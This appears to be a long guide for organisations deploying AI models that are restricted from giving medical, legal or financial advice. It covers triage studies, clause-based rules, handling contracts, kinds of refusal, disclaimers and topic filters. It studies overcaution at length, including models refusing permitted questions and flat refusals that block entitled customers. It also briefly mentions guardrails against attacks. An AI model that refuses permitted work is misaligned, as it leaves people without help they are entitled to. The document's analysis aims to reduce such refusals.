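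*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized study of what people decide to do about symptoms. In March 2024, 600 adults in Germany each read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem themselves, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a conventional symptom-checking app. The table gives the share who chose correctly.

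| Type of case | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Emergency | 68.2% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| Needs a doctor, not urgent | 83.8% | 85.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Can treat it themselves | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |

ChatGPT did not improve decisions overall. It made people more cautious, so even fewer recognized a problem they could treat at home. An unnecessary appointment does far less harm than a missed emergency, and the study found no sign that ChatGPT's advice made people miss emergencies. The improvement in recognizing emergencies was not statistically significant for either tool. The results give little reason to expect much benefit from a chatbot, but they also give little support to the fear that it will falsely reassure people.

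The participants read ChatGPT's reply to a standard question that the researchers had submitted, so they could not leave out details or ask follow-up questions. They were also imagining someone else's symptoms, and the early 2024 version of ChatGPT is now well out of date.

Breda and colleagues tested whether AI assistants diagnose more accurately when they question the user. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five assistants built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the questioning assistants were on average about 28% more accurate, measured by whether the right diagnosis was among their top five. They were also more accurate than clinicians who read the same conversations but could not ask questions.

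A deployer may therefore be able to lower p by having the assistant ask questions before answering, instead of refusing every question about symptoms. But in the United States, a clinic's assistant is more likely to legally count as a medical device if it interviews patients and suggests diagnoses.

### The ChatGPT Health triage study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested its triage, meaning how well it judged urgency, on 60 written cases. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms, which gave 960 replies. In each reply, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.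 Three physicians had set the correct level.

In cases with a single correct level of care, ChatGPT Health did best on those of intermediate urgency. It was right for 93.0% of cases that needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9% of those that needed one within 48 hours. It recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home.

The figure for emergencies attracted a lot of attention, but it comes from a narrow test. ChatGPT Health made 33 errors in 64 replies to versions of four written cases, which covered only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. In an additional test of stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 replies. The study therefore found a serious weakness in emergencies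 where recognising the danger depends on how a condition is developing, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

The answer format also affects the measured error rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original cases to six other models. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little care in 17% of replies in the original format. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 50% for free answers and 21% for single-letter answers to the same messages. Many of the free answers were conditional, such as advice to check blood sugar now and go to an emergency department if it was high. The scoring counted these as errors if their main advice was to see a doctor that day. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health,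 so they did not show that its errors came from the format.

None of these percentages can be used as p. In all 33 errors, ChatGPT Health still told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That delay could be dangerous, but an assistant that only said it could not discuss symptoms would not have sent any of these patients to a doctor. So even a strict restriction needs an exception that lets the assistant direct people to emergency care.

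Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that one of ChatGPT Health's safeguards was inconsistent. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when a patient reported thoughts of taking an overdose, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message. A deployer that relies on an automatic safeguard to make a permissive rule safe should test the safeguard on messages that include irrelevant details.

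### Health answers from newer models and in real use

Some newer models make fewer errors of this kind. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4.7% of replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In high-risk cases the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. For psychiatric emergencies, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reported a rate of 5.5% to 6.7%, depending on the analysis.

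If every such error did harm, ChatGPT-5.5's overall rate would be just below the example threshold of 4.8%, but its rate in high-risk cases would be well above it. Refusals are also most dangerous in high-risk cases, because q is high there. Following the simple formula would therefore mean refusing to answer the people who most need to be told to get help.

Evidence from actual conversations is less encouraging. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found 15,555 conversations about health and had another AI model rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies. Depending on the country, 20.6% to 26.3% of these conversations contained at least one reply that the model rated high-risk. The share was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or the care of a condition,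 and 8% to 12% for general health information.

These ratings come from a model, and the study did not measure how often a high-risk reply leads to serious harm, so a deployer has to guess. If one in ten high-risk replies does, p is about 1% for general information and 3% to 5% for symptoms and conditions, a range that includes the 4.8% threshold. If one in five does, p stays below 3% for general information but rises to between 7% and 10% for symptoms and conditions, which is above the threshold. Under either guess, the assistant should answer general questions, but the decision on symptoms and conditions depends on which guess is closer.

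Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also had the rater reconsider each reply in light of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations that had looked safe were unsafe for that person. Advice on heavy lifting, for example, may suit most adults but not someone who has recently had surgery. A clinic's assistant that has no information about the patient cannot adjust its advice to them, which is a reason to be stricter about personal recommendations than about general facts.

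### Legal and money answers

In law, a model may be able to pick out a correct answer but not write one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 out of 1 on questions with fixed options. No model scored above 0.451 for correctness when it had to write its own answer. Human experts gave somewhat higher scores than the automatic scoring did, but ranked the models in nearly the same order. The experts also checked the legal rules that the models cited and found that only 53.2% were correct. Nearly all the rest were real rules that did not apply.

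These results weaken the case for a common compromise, letting the assistant give general legal information but no personal advice. That rule makes the deployer less likely to be practicing law, but a general explanation can still rest on the wrong statute. A housing charity could reduce this risk by having the assistant answer from texts that its lawyers have checked. Models may also handle Colombian law less well than the law of countries that their training data covers more fully.

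Chatbots probably give people who represent themselves in court worse answers than legal test scores suggest. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that these tests usually give the model facts that an expert has selected and organized. A tenant without a lawyer may bury the important date in a long story, leave it out or misunderstand what the law requires. Lou and Shin therefore treat existing test scores as an upper limit on how well models perform for such people. Their argument weakens claims that chatbots already give people access to justice, but the tenant still has to compare the chatbot with no help at all.

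For financial questions, a bank can at least estimate the costs in pounds. Suppose a customer has £50,000 in a pension fund that charges 0.75% a year, and a similar fund charges 0.40%. Ignoring growth, staying in the first fund for ten years costs the customer about £1,750 more, which is R, the cost of refusing to help. If a bad recommendation would make the customer give up a guarantee worth £10,000, the threshold is 1,750/11,750, or about 15%. The bank would have to estimate p by testing the assistant on its own products, because error rates on questions about asthma or Colombian statutes don't show how often it will be wrong about pensions.

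A bank without permission to give advice must decline to recommend the move, whatever the calculation shows. But it can use the same reasoning to decide whether its assistant should answer questions the law allows it to answer, such as what each fund charges. The assistant can look up the charges in a current price list, so p should be very low. A customer who never learns them could lose the same £1,750.

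## Writing rules for borderline questions and choosing the reply

A bank that has decided to state each fund's fees but not recommend a fund still has to put that decision into written rules. The rules should be specific enough that two people applying them to the same question reach the same result. "Do not give medical advice" is too vague for that. If a patient asks a clinic's assistant about a drug's common side effects, one person would answer because the leaflet lists them, and another would decline because the question is medical. The rule also leaves open what the assistant should do instead, such as quote the leaflet or give a pharmacist's number.

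### Trigger, scope and effect

Liu and colleagues point out that a rule like this leaves out when it applies. They convert each written rule into clauses with three parts. The trigger is when the clause applies, which can depend on what the user wants, what they said earlier or the state of their account. The scope is the part of the reply it governs, such as a recommendation or a single figure. The effect is what the assistant must do with that part.

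There are six possible effects: permit, prohibit, ask for something first, disclose, withhold, and pass to another person or service. Permitting and prohibiting apply to kinds of help, while disclosing and withholding apply to particular pieces of information. A clinic could replace "do not give medical advice" with clauses like these:

| Trigger | Scope | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks what a drug, test or condition is | Facts from the clinic's approved leaflets | Permit |
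| The user asks what a particular person should take, stop or change | The recommendation | Prohibit |
| The user asks about side effects without naming the drug | The list of side effects | Ask which drug first |
| A logged-in patient asks for their own test result | The figure and the laboratory's printed range | Disclose |
| The user asks for someone else's test result | The result | Withhold |
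| The user describes signs of an emergency | The start of the reply | Pass to emergency services |

If a patient asks whether to double the dose of a blood-pressure drug, the rule prohibits the assistant only from making a recommendation. The assistant can still explain what the drug does, list its side effects and say how to reach the doctor who prescribed it. Under the original one-line rule, it might have refused to answer at all.

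One message can trigger several clauses, so the clinic also needs an order of priority. A sensible order is the emergency clause first, then the prohibitions, each applied only to the part of the reply it covers, and then the permissions for everything else.

Organizations tend to write more rules about what they forbid than about what they allow. Liu and colleagues sorted 14,309 clauses from the rules of invented organizations and found that 43.2% were prohibitions, 13.7% were permissions, and 15.1% called for disclosing something. Real organizations' rules may differ. But a model given many prohibitions and few permissions has little guidance when a permitted question sounds forbidden, so it is likely to over-refuse.

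Converting rules into clauses takes judgment. Two AI models independently checked 120 of the converted clauses against the original wording, and they agreed with each other on only 80.8%. The person responsible for the original rule, usually a lawyer or compliance officer, should therefore read the clauses before anyone uses them. None of the six effects clearly covers a compulsory notice, such as a statement that the user is talking to an AI, so a deployer that must show one should list it separately.

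### The handling contract

Clauses are general, so a tester needs to know what they require for a particular question. Liu and colleagues write a "handling contract" for each test question, which lists what the reply must include and avoid. Their running example is about lunch options for a customer with diabetes. One rule requires the chatbot to describe ingredients and nutrition facts when asked, and another forbids personalized medical advice.

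Suppose the customer asks, "I have diabetes. Is the chicken wrap a good lunch for me?" A contract for this question might read:

- **Must include:** the wrap's published carbohydrate and sugar content, and a statement that the assistant cannot say whether it suits the customer's diabetes.
- **Must avoid:** calling the wrap safe, suitable or good for someone with diabetes, and suggesting any change to medication.

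If R is the set of required items, F the set of forbidden items and H the set of things the reply actually does, the reply passes only if

R ⊆ H and F ∩ H = ∅.

A flat refusal fails because it leaves out the carbohydrate figure, even though it contains nothing forbidden. A friendly reply that gives the figure but adds "so it's a great choice for you" also fails, because that addition is forbidden. The contract does not fix the wording, so a passing reply can be two sentences long or ten.

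If a bank has no permission to give investment advice, the contract for "Should I move my pension into this fund?" could require the reply to state clearly that the assistant cannot recommend a fund, list the fund's charges and main risks, and explain how to reach an authorized adviser. Forbidden items would include any opinion of the fund, a list of only its attractive features, and "I'd leave it where it is", which also counts as advice in Britain.

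Contracts make grading more reliable. When the model Gemini 3 Flash graded 200 replies, it agreed with human graders on 80.5% of them when given the contract, and on 56.5% when given the organization's full set of rules. With a contract, the grader doesn't have to work out which rules apply and how they combine.

A deployer can also use contracts to test its rules before it has a chatbot. If a compliance officer and a product manager write different contracts for the same question, the rule is unclear, and no model will follow it consistently. They should write the contracts before seeing any replies, because seeing them makes it tempting to lower the standard to what the model already does.

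### A ladder of four questions

Questions in all three fields range from the meaning of a term to what the asker should do. Writing out one question of each kind quickly shows where a deployer's rules are unclear. The last column of the table assumes that no professional reviews the reply.

| Kind of question | Law | Medicine | Money | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | What is an eviction order? | What does "hypertension" mean? | What is an annual fund charge? | Answer |
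| General rule | How long do tenants have to appeal? | What blood pressure counts as high? | At what age can people take money from a personal pension? | Answer |
| Application | My order is dated May 3. Can I still appeal? | Mine was 150 over 95 this morning. Is that high? | I'm 60. Can I take money from mine? | Disputed |
| Recommendation | Should I appeal? | Should I double my dose? | Should I move my pension into this fund? | Usually decline |

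An assistant can define terms with little risk anywhere. It can also safely explain general rules in most places, provided it gets them right. The main exception is American securities law, which can treat even a general opinion about shares and other assets as advice. A one-sided selection of information, such as a list of only the reasons to appeal, can also amount to advice.

Application questions are the hardest to classify, and law, medicine and finance treat them differently. Telling a tenant that a deadline has passed applies the law to that tenant's facts. This counts as legal advice under the broad definitions in some American states, but it is lawful in England. A cautious American deployer could have the assistant state the time limit, explain which date on the order it runs from and let the tenant count the days, but the tenant could miscount and lose their home. Where the law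 allows it, the assistant should calculate the deadline and show how it did so.

In medicine, the assistant can say that a blood pressure reading of 150 over 95 is above the threshold on a published chart, but "You have hypertension" is a diagnosis. The difference matters to the patient as well as to a regulator, because doctors don't normally diagnose high blood pressure from a single reading. A good reply would explain that one high reading can have several causes and say how to get it checked.

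Financial questions need a different distinction, between eligibility and suitability, and a bank should write a separate clause for each. An assistant can tell a 60-year-old whether they may draw on a pension without judging the merits of any investment. "This fund suits someone of your age" also applies general knowledge to the customer's facts, but British and EU rules treat it as a personal recommendation. Tax may need a third clause, because Anthropic's usage policy requires professional review of advice on a person's own taxes.

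Recommendations are sometimes allowed, as the English housing charity shows. "See a doctor today" is also a recommendation, so a clinic that forbids its assistant to tell anyone what to do must write an exception to allow it.

### Cases that the ladder does not settle

Users often reveal personal facts halfway through a conversation. Suppose a customer asks what a fund charges, mentions being 61 with a large debt, and then types, "So is it any good?" On its own, that question is a request for a general opinion, but after the earlier messages the customer is asking for a personal recommendation. The rule's trigger should therefore depend on the whole conversation. It is also a mistake to forbid every later question. The assistant can still say what the fund charges, for example, because the charge is the same for a customer with debts.

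Some facts that users volunteer should change an otherwise general answer. If a patient mentions being pregnant and then asks for a drug's common side effects, the assistant should include the leaflet's pregnancy warning. Choosing facts to suit one person brings the reply closer to personalized advice, but leaving out the warning would be more dangerous.

A ban on advice about "the user's condition" doesn't cover questions asked for someone else. "My mother takes warfarin. Can she have ibuprofen?" concerns a particular patient, so the rule should refer to any particular person. It should also cover questions about a supposedly hypothetical 61-year-old man with exactly the same savings as the user. The assistant can still quote the warfarin leaflet's warning about painkillers and bleeding, and tell the user to check with a pharmacist before their mother takes anything.

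A user acting for someone else may have no right to that person's information. Liu and colleagues describe a chatbot that went ahead with a refund requested by a passenger's spouse, although the rules required a check specific to the passenger and a transfer to staff. A deployer can add a clause requiring the assistant to ask for proof of authority first, but should test that the assistant waits for the proof, since models often release the information too early.

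"What do most people do?" is a factual question, and a published figure with its source is a reasonable answer. But if the customer has just asked "Should I move my pension?", the same figure looks like a suggestion to follow the majority. In Britain, a suggestion designed for "people like you" may also need permission for targeted support. The bank could let the assistant give published figures about all savers, prohibit it from narrowing them to match the customer, and require it to add that a common choice may not suit everyone.

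Someone who asks an assistant to interpret a document is usually also asking for an explanation of it, which is easier to give. The assistant can say what a cholesterol test measures, what range the laboratory printed and whether the patient's figure falls inside it. What the figure means for the patient's heart depends on their age, medicines and medical history. The assistant can also put a clause about a landlord's right of entry into plain English without deciding whether the clause is enforceable or whether the landlord broke it. A clinic that uses Claude should probably stop at the explanation, because Anthropic's terms require review before the assistant interprets someone's results.

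The rules need an emergency clause that overrides the rest, even in a bank's assistant, because people mention chest pain or thoughts of suicide in all sorts of conversations. The clause should add to the reply without removing permitted information. In Choi and colleagues' example of the collapsed colleague, a standard message to call an ambulance would leave out the entrance the user asked about. Legal and financial questions can be urgent too. A tenant with a hearing tomorrow needs a duty lawyer's number. If a caller is telling a customer to move their savings, the customer needs to hear "stop, this may be a scam" and reach the fraud team.

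Mixed requests often have a factual version that the assistant can answer. If the customer with diabetes asks which lunch is best, the assistant can sort the menu by carbohydrate content and say that it has done so. Calling the first item the best one for the customer's diabetes would be medical advice. A bank's assistant can likewise sort funds by annual charge, as long as the customer chooses the criterion and the assistant does not present the cheapest fund as the right choice.

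### The replies a deployer can choose from

When a question is wholly or partly forbidden, the assistant can reply in several ways. For the pension question, they might look like this:

- A flat refusal: "I can't help with that."
- A refusal with reasons: "This service isn't authorized to recommend investments, so I can't say whether you should move your pension."
- A partial answer, which gives the fund's charges and risks and says that the assistant cannot recommend the move.
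- General information with a disclaimer, such as an explanation of how to compare pension funds, followed by "This is not financial advice."
- A referral, which connects the customer to an authorized adviser or says how to reach one.

The deployer can combine these replies, and the best one for the pension question is probably a partial answer with a reason and a referral. A flat refusal is rarely the best choice, because the customer cannot tell whether to rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up. It is suitable when a customer asks a bank's assistant about a rash, if the assistant adds a sentence on where to get medical help.

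The reason given for a refusal should be true and should not blame the customer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* sorted the reasons that 16 models gave for refusing harmful requests into claims of inability, appeals to the model's own rules, and ethical objections. Most of the models relied mainly on ethical objections, which imply that the user did something wrong by asking. That may be fair when someone asks for help with a crime, but a customer who asks about a pension has done nothing wrong. Claiming inability would be false, because the model could produce a recommendation and may do so if the customer rephrases. For regulated advice, the accurate reason is that the service isn't authorized to give it, or that its operator has chosen not to.

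The same study distinguishes offering an alternative from providing one. An assistant that says "I can tell you about the fund's charges if you like" makes the customer ask again for information the bank already allows it to give. The assistant should usually just state the charges.

### How users judge different refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues measured how people react to different kinds of refusal. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant asked four simulated chatbots two questions each, which produced 3,840 rated replies. For each question, the researchers gave the participant an innocent or a malicious motive to imagine. The chatbot then either answered in full or gave one of four kinds of refusal.

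The table shows the average difference from a full answer, in points on a seven-point scale. Redirection means declining and offering related information.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with reasons | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
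| Partial answer | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Full answers scored about 5.5 for satisfaction, partial answers about 4.1 and flat refusals about 2.1. Giving reasons improved transparency far more than satisfaction. The imagined motive affected the ratings far less than whether the reply matched what the participant expected.

These differences are large, but they may not hold for a bank's or clinic's assistant. The questions covered subjects such as how vaccines work, classic jokes and high-return investment strategies, and none asked for a recommendation based on the participant's own circumstances. People may be less annoyed when an assistant declines to choose their pension fund than when it refuses to explain how vaccines work. Participants also saw only one reply to each question and had nothing at stake.

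A bigger problem is that Zheng and colleagues made their partial answers deliberately vague, with no statement that anything was missing. A customer who received one might think it was all the bank knew, or read an opinion of the fund into it. The study did not test an honest version, which would give the permitted facts in full and say what it leaves out. Customers might like that version less than the vague one because it openly refuses part of the request, or more because its facts are specific. Either way, a deployer should choose it, because the customer needs to know that the reply does not answer whether to move the pension.

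Deployers cannot count on models to give partial answers by default. The nine models in the study gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal, and the scoring models that developers use in training often ranked partial answers lowest. All of these models are old, and at least one large developer has since changed its approach.

### OpenAI's move to safe partial answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, published by OpenAI in August 2025, describes a training method that moves away from outright refusal. Earlier training taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. In the new method, training is based on the reply rather than the request. The model first learns to reason about OpenAI's written policies. Training then rewards helpful replies, including those that help indirectly by suggesting a safer alternative, and penalizes unsafe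 content in proportion to its severity.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained in this way, with o3, an older model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, its remaining failures were less serious, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in other ways too, but controlled experiments found differences in the same direction.

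Judging the reply instead of the request works well for topic restrictions, since a question about a pension can receive a lawful or an unlawful answer. Penalizing harm in training works less well, because it is unlikely to discourage a harmless recommendation that the bank is not authorized to make. The bank still has to state its own prohibition and test it.

### Whether warnings change what users do

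A disclaimer is the easiest thing to add to a reply, but general ones seem to achieve little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases to diagnose, then showed them feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. The students changed their answer 15.9% of the time when the feedback came with a prominent warning and 15.3% when it did not. They seldom followed the AI even without a warning, so a warning had little room to make them more cautious. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

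*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies on how people use AI advice, likewise found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures examined. This may be because users who see the same warning on every reply stop noticing it, and because some take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of an honest system and trust it more (*The Transparency Trap*, 2026).

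Warnings can also make people rely less on good answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer difficult logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, then answer again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer and two other ways of making people more careful. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally on correct advice as well. The disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad on the logic questions but not on the beans. A bank customer who reads "AI can make mistakes" under every reply may also ignore a correct warning about an exit fee.

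More specific warnings seem to work better, though the evidence is limited. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) describes an experiment in which 32 people put medication questions to simulated voice assistants and received advice that clinicians considered harmful. When a reply ended by telling them not to act on the advice before talking to a physician, participants were much more likely to say they would contact a health professional first. They were more likely to say they would follow the harmful advice if the assistant had correctly repeated their question. An assistant that shows it has understood someone may therefore lead them to trust its answer more than they should.

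That study recorded only what people said they would do, and so did a less encouraging one. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 medical conversations with a chatbot. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion, and 11% to 36% thought wrong advice was accurate, depending on the conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign the disclaimers, which varied in wording, so the study cannot show which wording works.

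Making an answer easy to check seems more useful than warning that it may be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that citing sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, while adding explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Telling people where a system tends to fail also helped them catch errors. For example, a bank could write "This charge comes from the March price list; check it against the current factsheet", with a link. Few of the studies tested assistants run by organizations such as banks, and none compared topics, so it is unclear whether customers already check answers about money more carefully than answers on other topics.

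A contract or a law may still require a disclaimer, but a deployer should not relax a prohibition just because a disclaimer will appear under the reply.

### Sending the user to a person

Models already refer most patients to a professional. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025 and graded the 908 replies on a five-step scale:

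1. No disclaimer or referral.
2. A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor."
3. Advice to see a professional if the symptoms last, get worse or change.
4. Advice to see a professional.
5. Advice to see a professional urgently.

Ninety-seven percent of the replies advised seeing a professional in at least some circumstances, and urgent cases received more urgent advice. The study that found a sharp fall in disclaimers in medical answers did not count advice to see a doctor, so the two findings are compatible.

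Three of the four models told the patient to see a professional in most replies about low-urgency symptoms, even though the researchers thought people could initially handle these with online advice. If nearly every reply ends with "see a doctor", the phrase does little to help patients judge whether they need one. GPT-4o, one of the four models tested, graded the replies and may have favoured those like its own. It also used the third step less often than human graders did, so the referrals may have been somewhat more selective than its grades suggest.

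A clinic can use the scale to write its rules. For minor symptoms, it could require step 3 with a time limit and a list of signs to watch for. It could require step 4 for anything that needs an examination and step 5 for anything covered by the emergency clause. The handling contract for each test question can then include the required step, so that a tester can mark both unnecessary and missing referrals as errors.

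Reis and colleagues did not measure whether patients follow referral advice. In Kopka and colleagues' self-triage experiment, ChatGPT's advice made people more cautious, even about problems they could treat at home. Referral advice therefore seems to influence decisions, at least imagined ones, and sometimes leads to unnecessary appointments.

A referral should also direct the user to help they can get. "Consult a lawyer" is little use to a tenant who cannot afford one, but the tenant can call a free advice line if the assistant gives its number and opening hours. A bank can go further by transferring the chat to an authorized adviser, along with the conversation so far, so that the customer does not have to repeat it. If no adviser is available, the assistant should say so and offer a time for a call.

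## Building the restriction: instructions, filters and training

A handling contract lists what a good reply to the pension question contains, but the bank still has to make its assistant produce that reply. It can write instructions for the model, put filters around it, train it, or stop customers from typing freely. Most deployers will want more than one of these.

Much of the published work deals with off-topic requests, such as asking a health-policy chatbot to write computer code. Restricting advice is harder because a question like "Should I move my pension into this fund?" is on topic for a bank's chatbot. Good results on off-topic requests therefore don't show that a method can distinguish stating a fund's charges from recommending the fund.

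### Instructions in the system prompt

The cheapest method is to put the rules in the system prompt. The bank can change them in minutes, and the model can apply a rule to only part of a reply, for example by stating the fund's charges and declining to recommend it. The main running cost comes from processing the instructions again with every question.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the British bank NatWest built to take reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. Its instructions cover the assistant's role, how it should behave, the order in which it should investigate, and a list of "Don'ts". Along with prohibitions, a restriction on advice needs permissions, such as "State a fund's published charges when asked, even if the customer also asks for a recommendation."

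A model has to interpret its instructions, so it may answer questions it should refuse and refuse questions it should answer. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) of Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) told GPT-4o to refuse anything off-topic, then tested it with single questions. It refused 97% of off-topic questions but also, by their figures, about 6% of permitted ones. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA put off-topic questions in the middle of banking conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo answered about a quarter of them. Both models are long out of date, but a deployer should still test its instructions in whole conversations, and test them again whenever the AI company updates the model, because the same instructions may then produce different behaviour.

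### Keyword lists and similarity

The simplest filter on users' questions is a list of words. AWS offers word filters that block exact matches for words or phrases the deployer chooses. These filters are fast, cheap and easy to explain to an auditor, but they block harmless questions and miss requests for advice. A bank that blocks the word "investment" will turn away a customer who asks about the fees on an investment account, but let through "Should I move my pension into this fund?" Word lists work better for fixed names, such as a product that the bank may not discuss.

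A similarity filter compares meanings instead. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The filter blocks a question if its embedding is close enough to those of example forbidden questions. This is also fast, but how close two embeddings are depends heavily on whether the texts share a subject. "What does this fund charge?" and "Is this fund worth what it charges?" are likely to have similar embeddings, although a bank may want to answer only the first. The filter will block both questions or let both through, depending on how strict the cut-off is.

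### GovTech's off-topic filter

A trained classifier learns the distinction from labelled examples, but a service that has not opened yet has no real questions to label. In 2024, GovTech's answer was to have a language model invent them:

1. Chua and colleagues defined an off-topic question as one that is irrelevant to the scope set by the system prompt. They also listed awkward cases, such as very short questions and questions in several languages.
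2. They had GPT-4o write system prompts for many imaginary assistants, with on-topic and off-topic questions for each. This produced more than two million pairs of system prompts and questions.
3. They trained two small classifiers on part of this data to predict whether a question was off-topic for its system prompt.
4. They tested the classifiers and several alternatives on about 17,000 pairs kept out of the training.

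The classifier reads the system prompt along with the question, so a deployer can use it with a new assistant without retraining it. The table compares the methods. Its last column is calculated from the precision that Chua and colleagues report, assuming that half of the test questions were off-topic.

| Method | Off-topic questions caught | On-topic questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier that reads both texts together | 99% | About 1% |
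| Trained classifier that reads them separately | 95% | About 1% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate judge, with no special training | 99% | About 5% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to refuse, and no filter | 97% | About 6% |
| Similarity to six example questions | 63% | About 4% |
| Similarity to the system prompt | 42% | About 1% |

The trained classifiers also needed little computing power: each could check about 2,000 questions a minute on a single, fairly modest graphics processor. They give a probability rather than a yes or no, so a deployer can set the cut-off according to how much worse it considers blocking a legitimate question than letting a restricted one through, or the reverse.

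The 99% figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, since the same model wrote both the training and test questions. The classifiers did about as well on questions written by other AI models, but real customers write differently. The off-topic questions also tended to be far from the assistant's subject. To use the method to restrict advice, a bank would have to generate pairs of questions on the same subject, one permitted and one forbidden, such as the two about the fund's charge. Its handling contracts would be a good source of these pairs.

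A newer approach needs only examples of permitted questions and rejects whatever looks too different from them. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) warns that such a filter may wrongly reject some user groups or topics more often than others. For example, a bank that sets its cut-off using questions in fluent English may turn away customers who write English as a second language more often, and the average error rate would not show this.

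### A second model that reads the rules

A deployer can also give the rules to a second language model and ask it to label each question. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a simple version at an archive of protein structures. Before the assistant searches its documents, a short call to a language model labels the message as on-topic or off-topic. Greetings and questions about submitting structures pass, but sales pitches and job applications do not. This is fairly easy because a job application is very different from a question about protein data.

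*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), from the ride-hailing company Uber, is the most detailed recent comparison. It considered four designs: similarity to stored examples, a trained classifier, a second model that reads the rules, and a hybrid that uses similarity for clear cases and the second model for the rest. Similarity was the fastest, but it needed a separate store of examples for every assistant and handled new kinds of question poorly. The trained classifier did well on assistants it had seen in training and worse on others. The hybrid was accurate but required maintaining two systems. Uber chose the model that reads the rules because staff can change what it blocks by editing a list.

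The content of that list made a large difference. Pal and colleagues tested several versions on messages for four imaginary assistants, one of them a bank's:

| What the second model read | Out-of-scope messages caught | Permitted messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of forbidden requests | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| A list of permitted requests | 83.3% | 3.7% |
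| The permitted list, revised after a study of its errors | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| The revised permitted list and the forbidden list | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of permitted requests works well because nobody can foresee every out-of-scope request. But the test favoured it, because the researchers labelled the messages using the same list. The forbidden list mostly described attacks, such as attempts to steal data, while many of the out-of-scope messages were ordinary requests meant for another assistant, such as asking the bank's assistant to book a flight. A forbidden list that named investment recommendations would presumably catch more than 14.5% of requests for them. A bank probably needs both lists, with "published charges of a fund" on the permitted list rather than just "funds".

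Uber's filter also blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. A filter on the question can only pass or block the whole message. Blocking it may be right when the forbidden request is an attack, but it is wrong when a customer asks, "What does this fund charge, and should I move my pension into it?", because the bank's contract for that question requires the assistant to state the charge.

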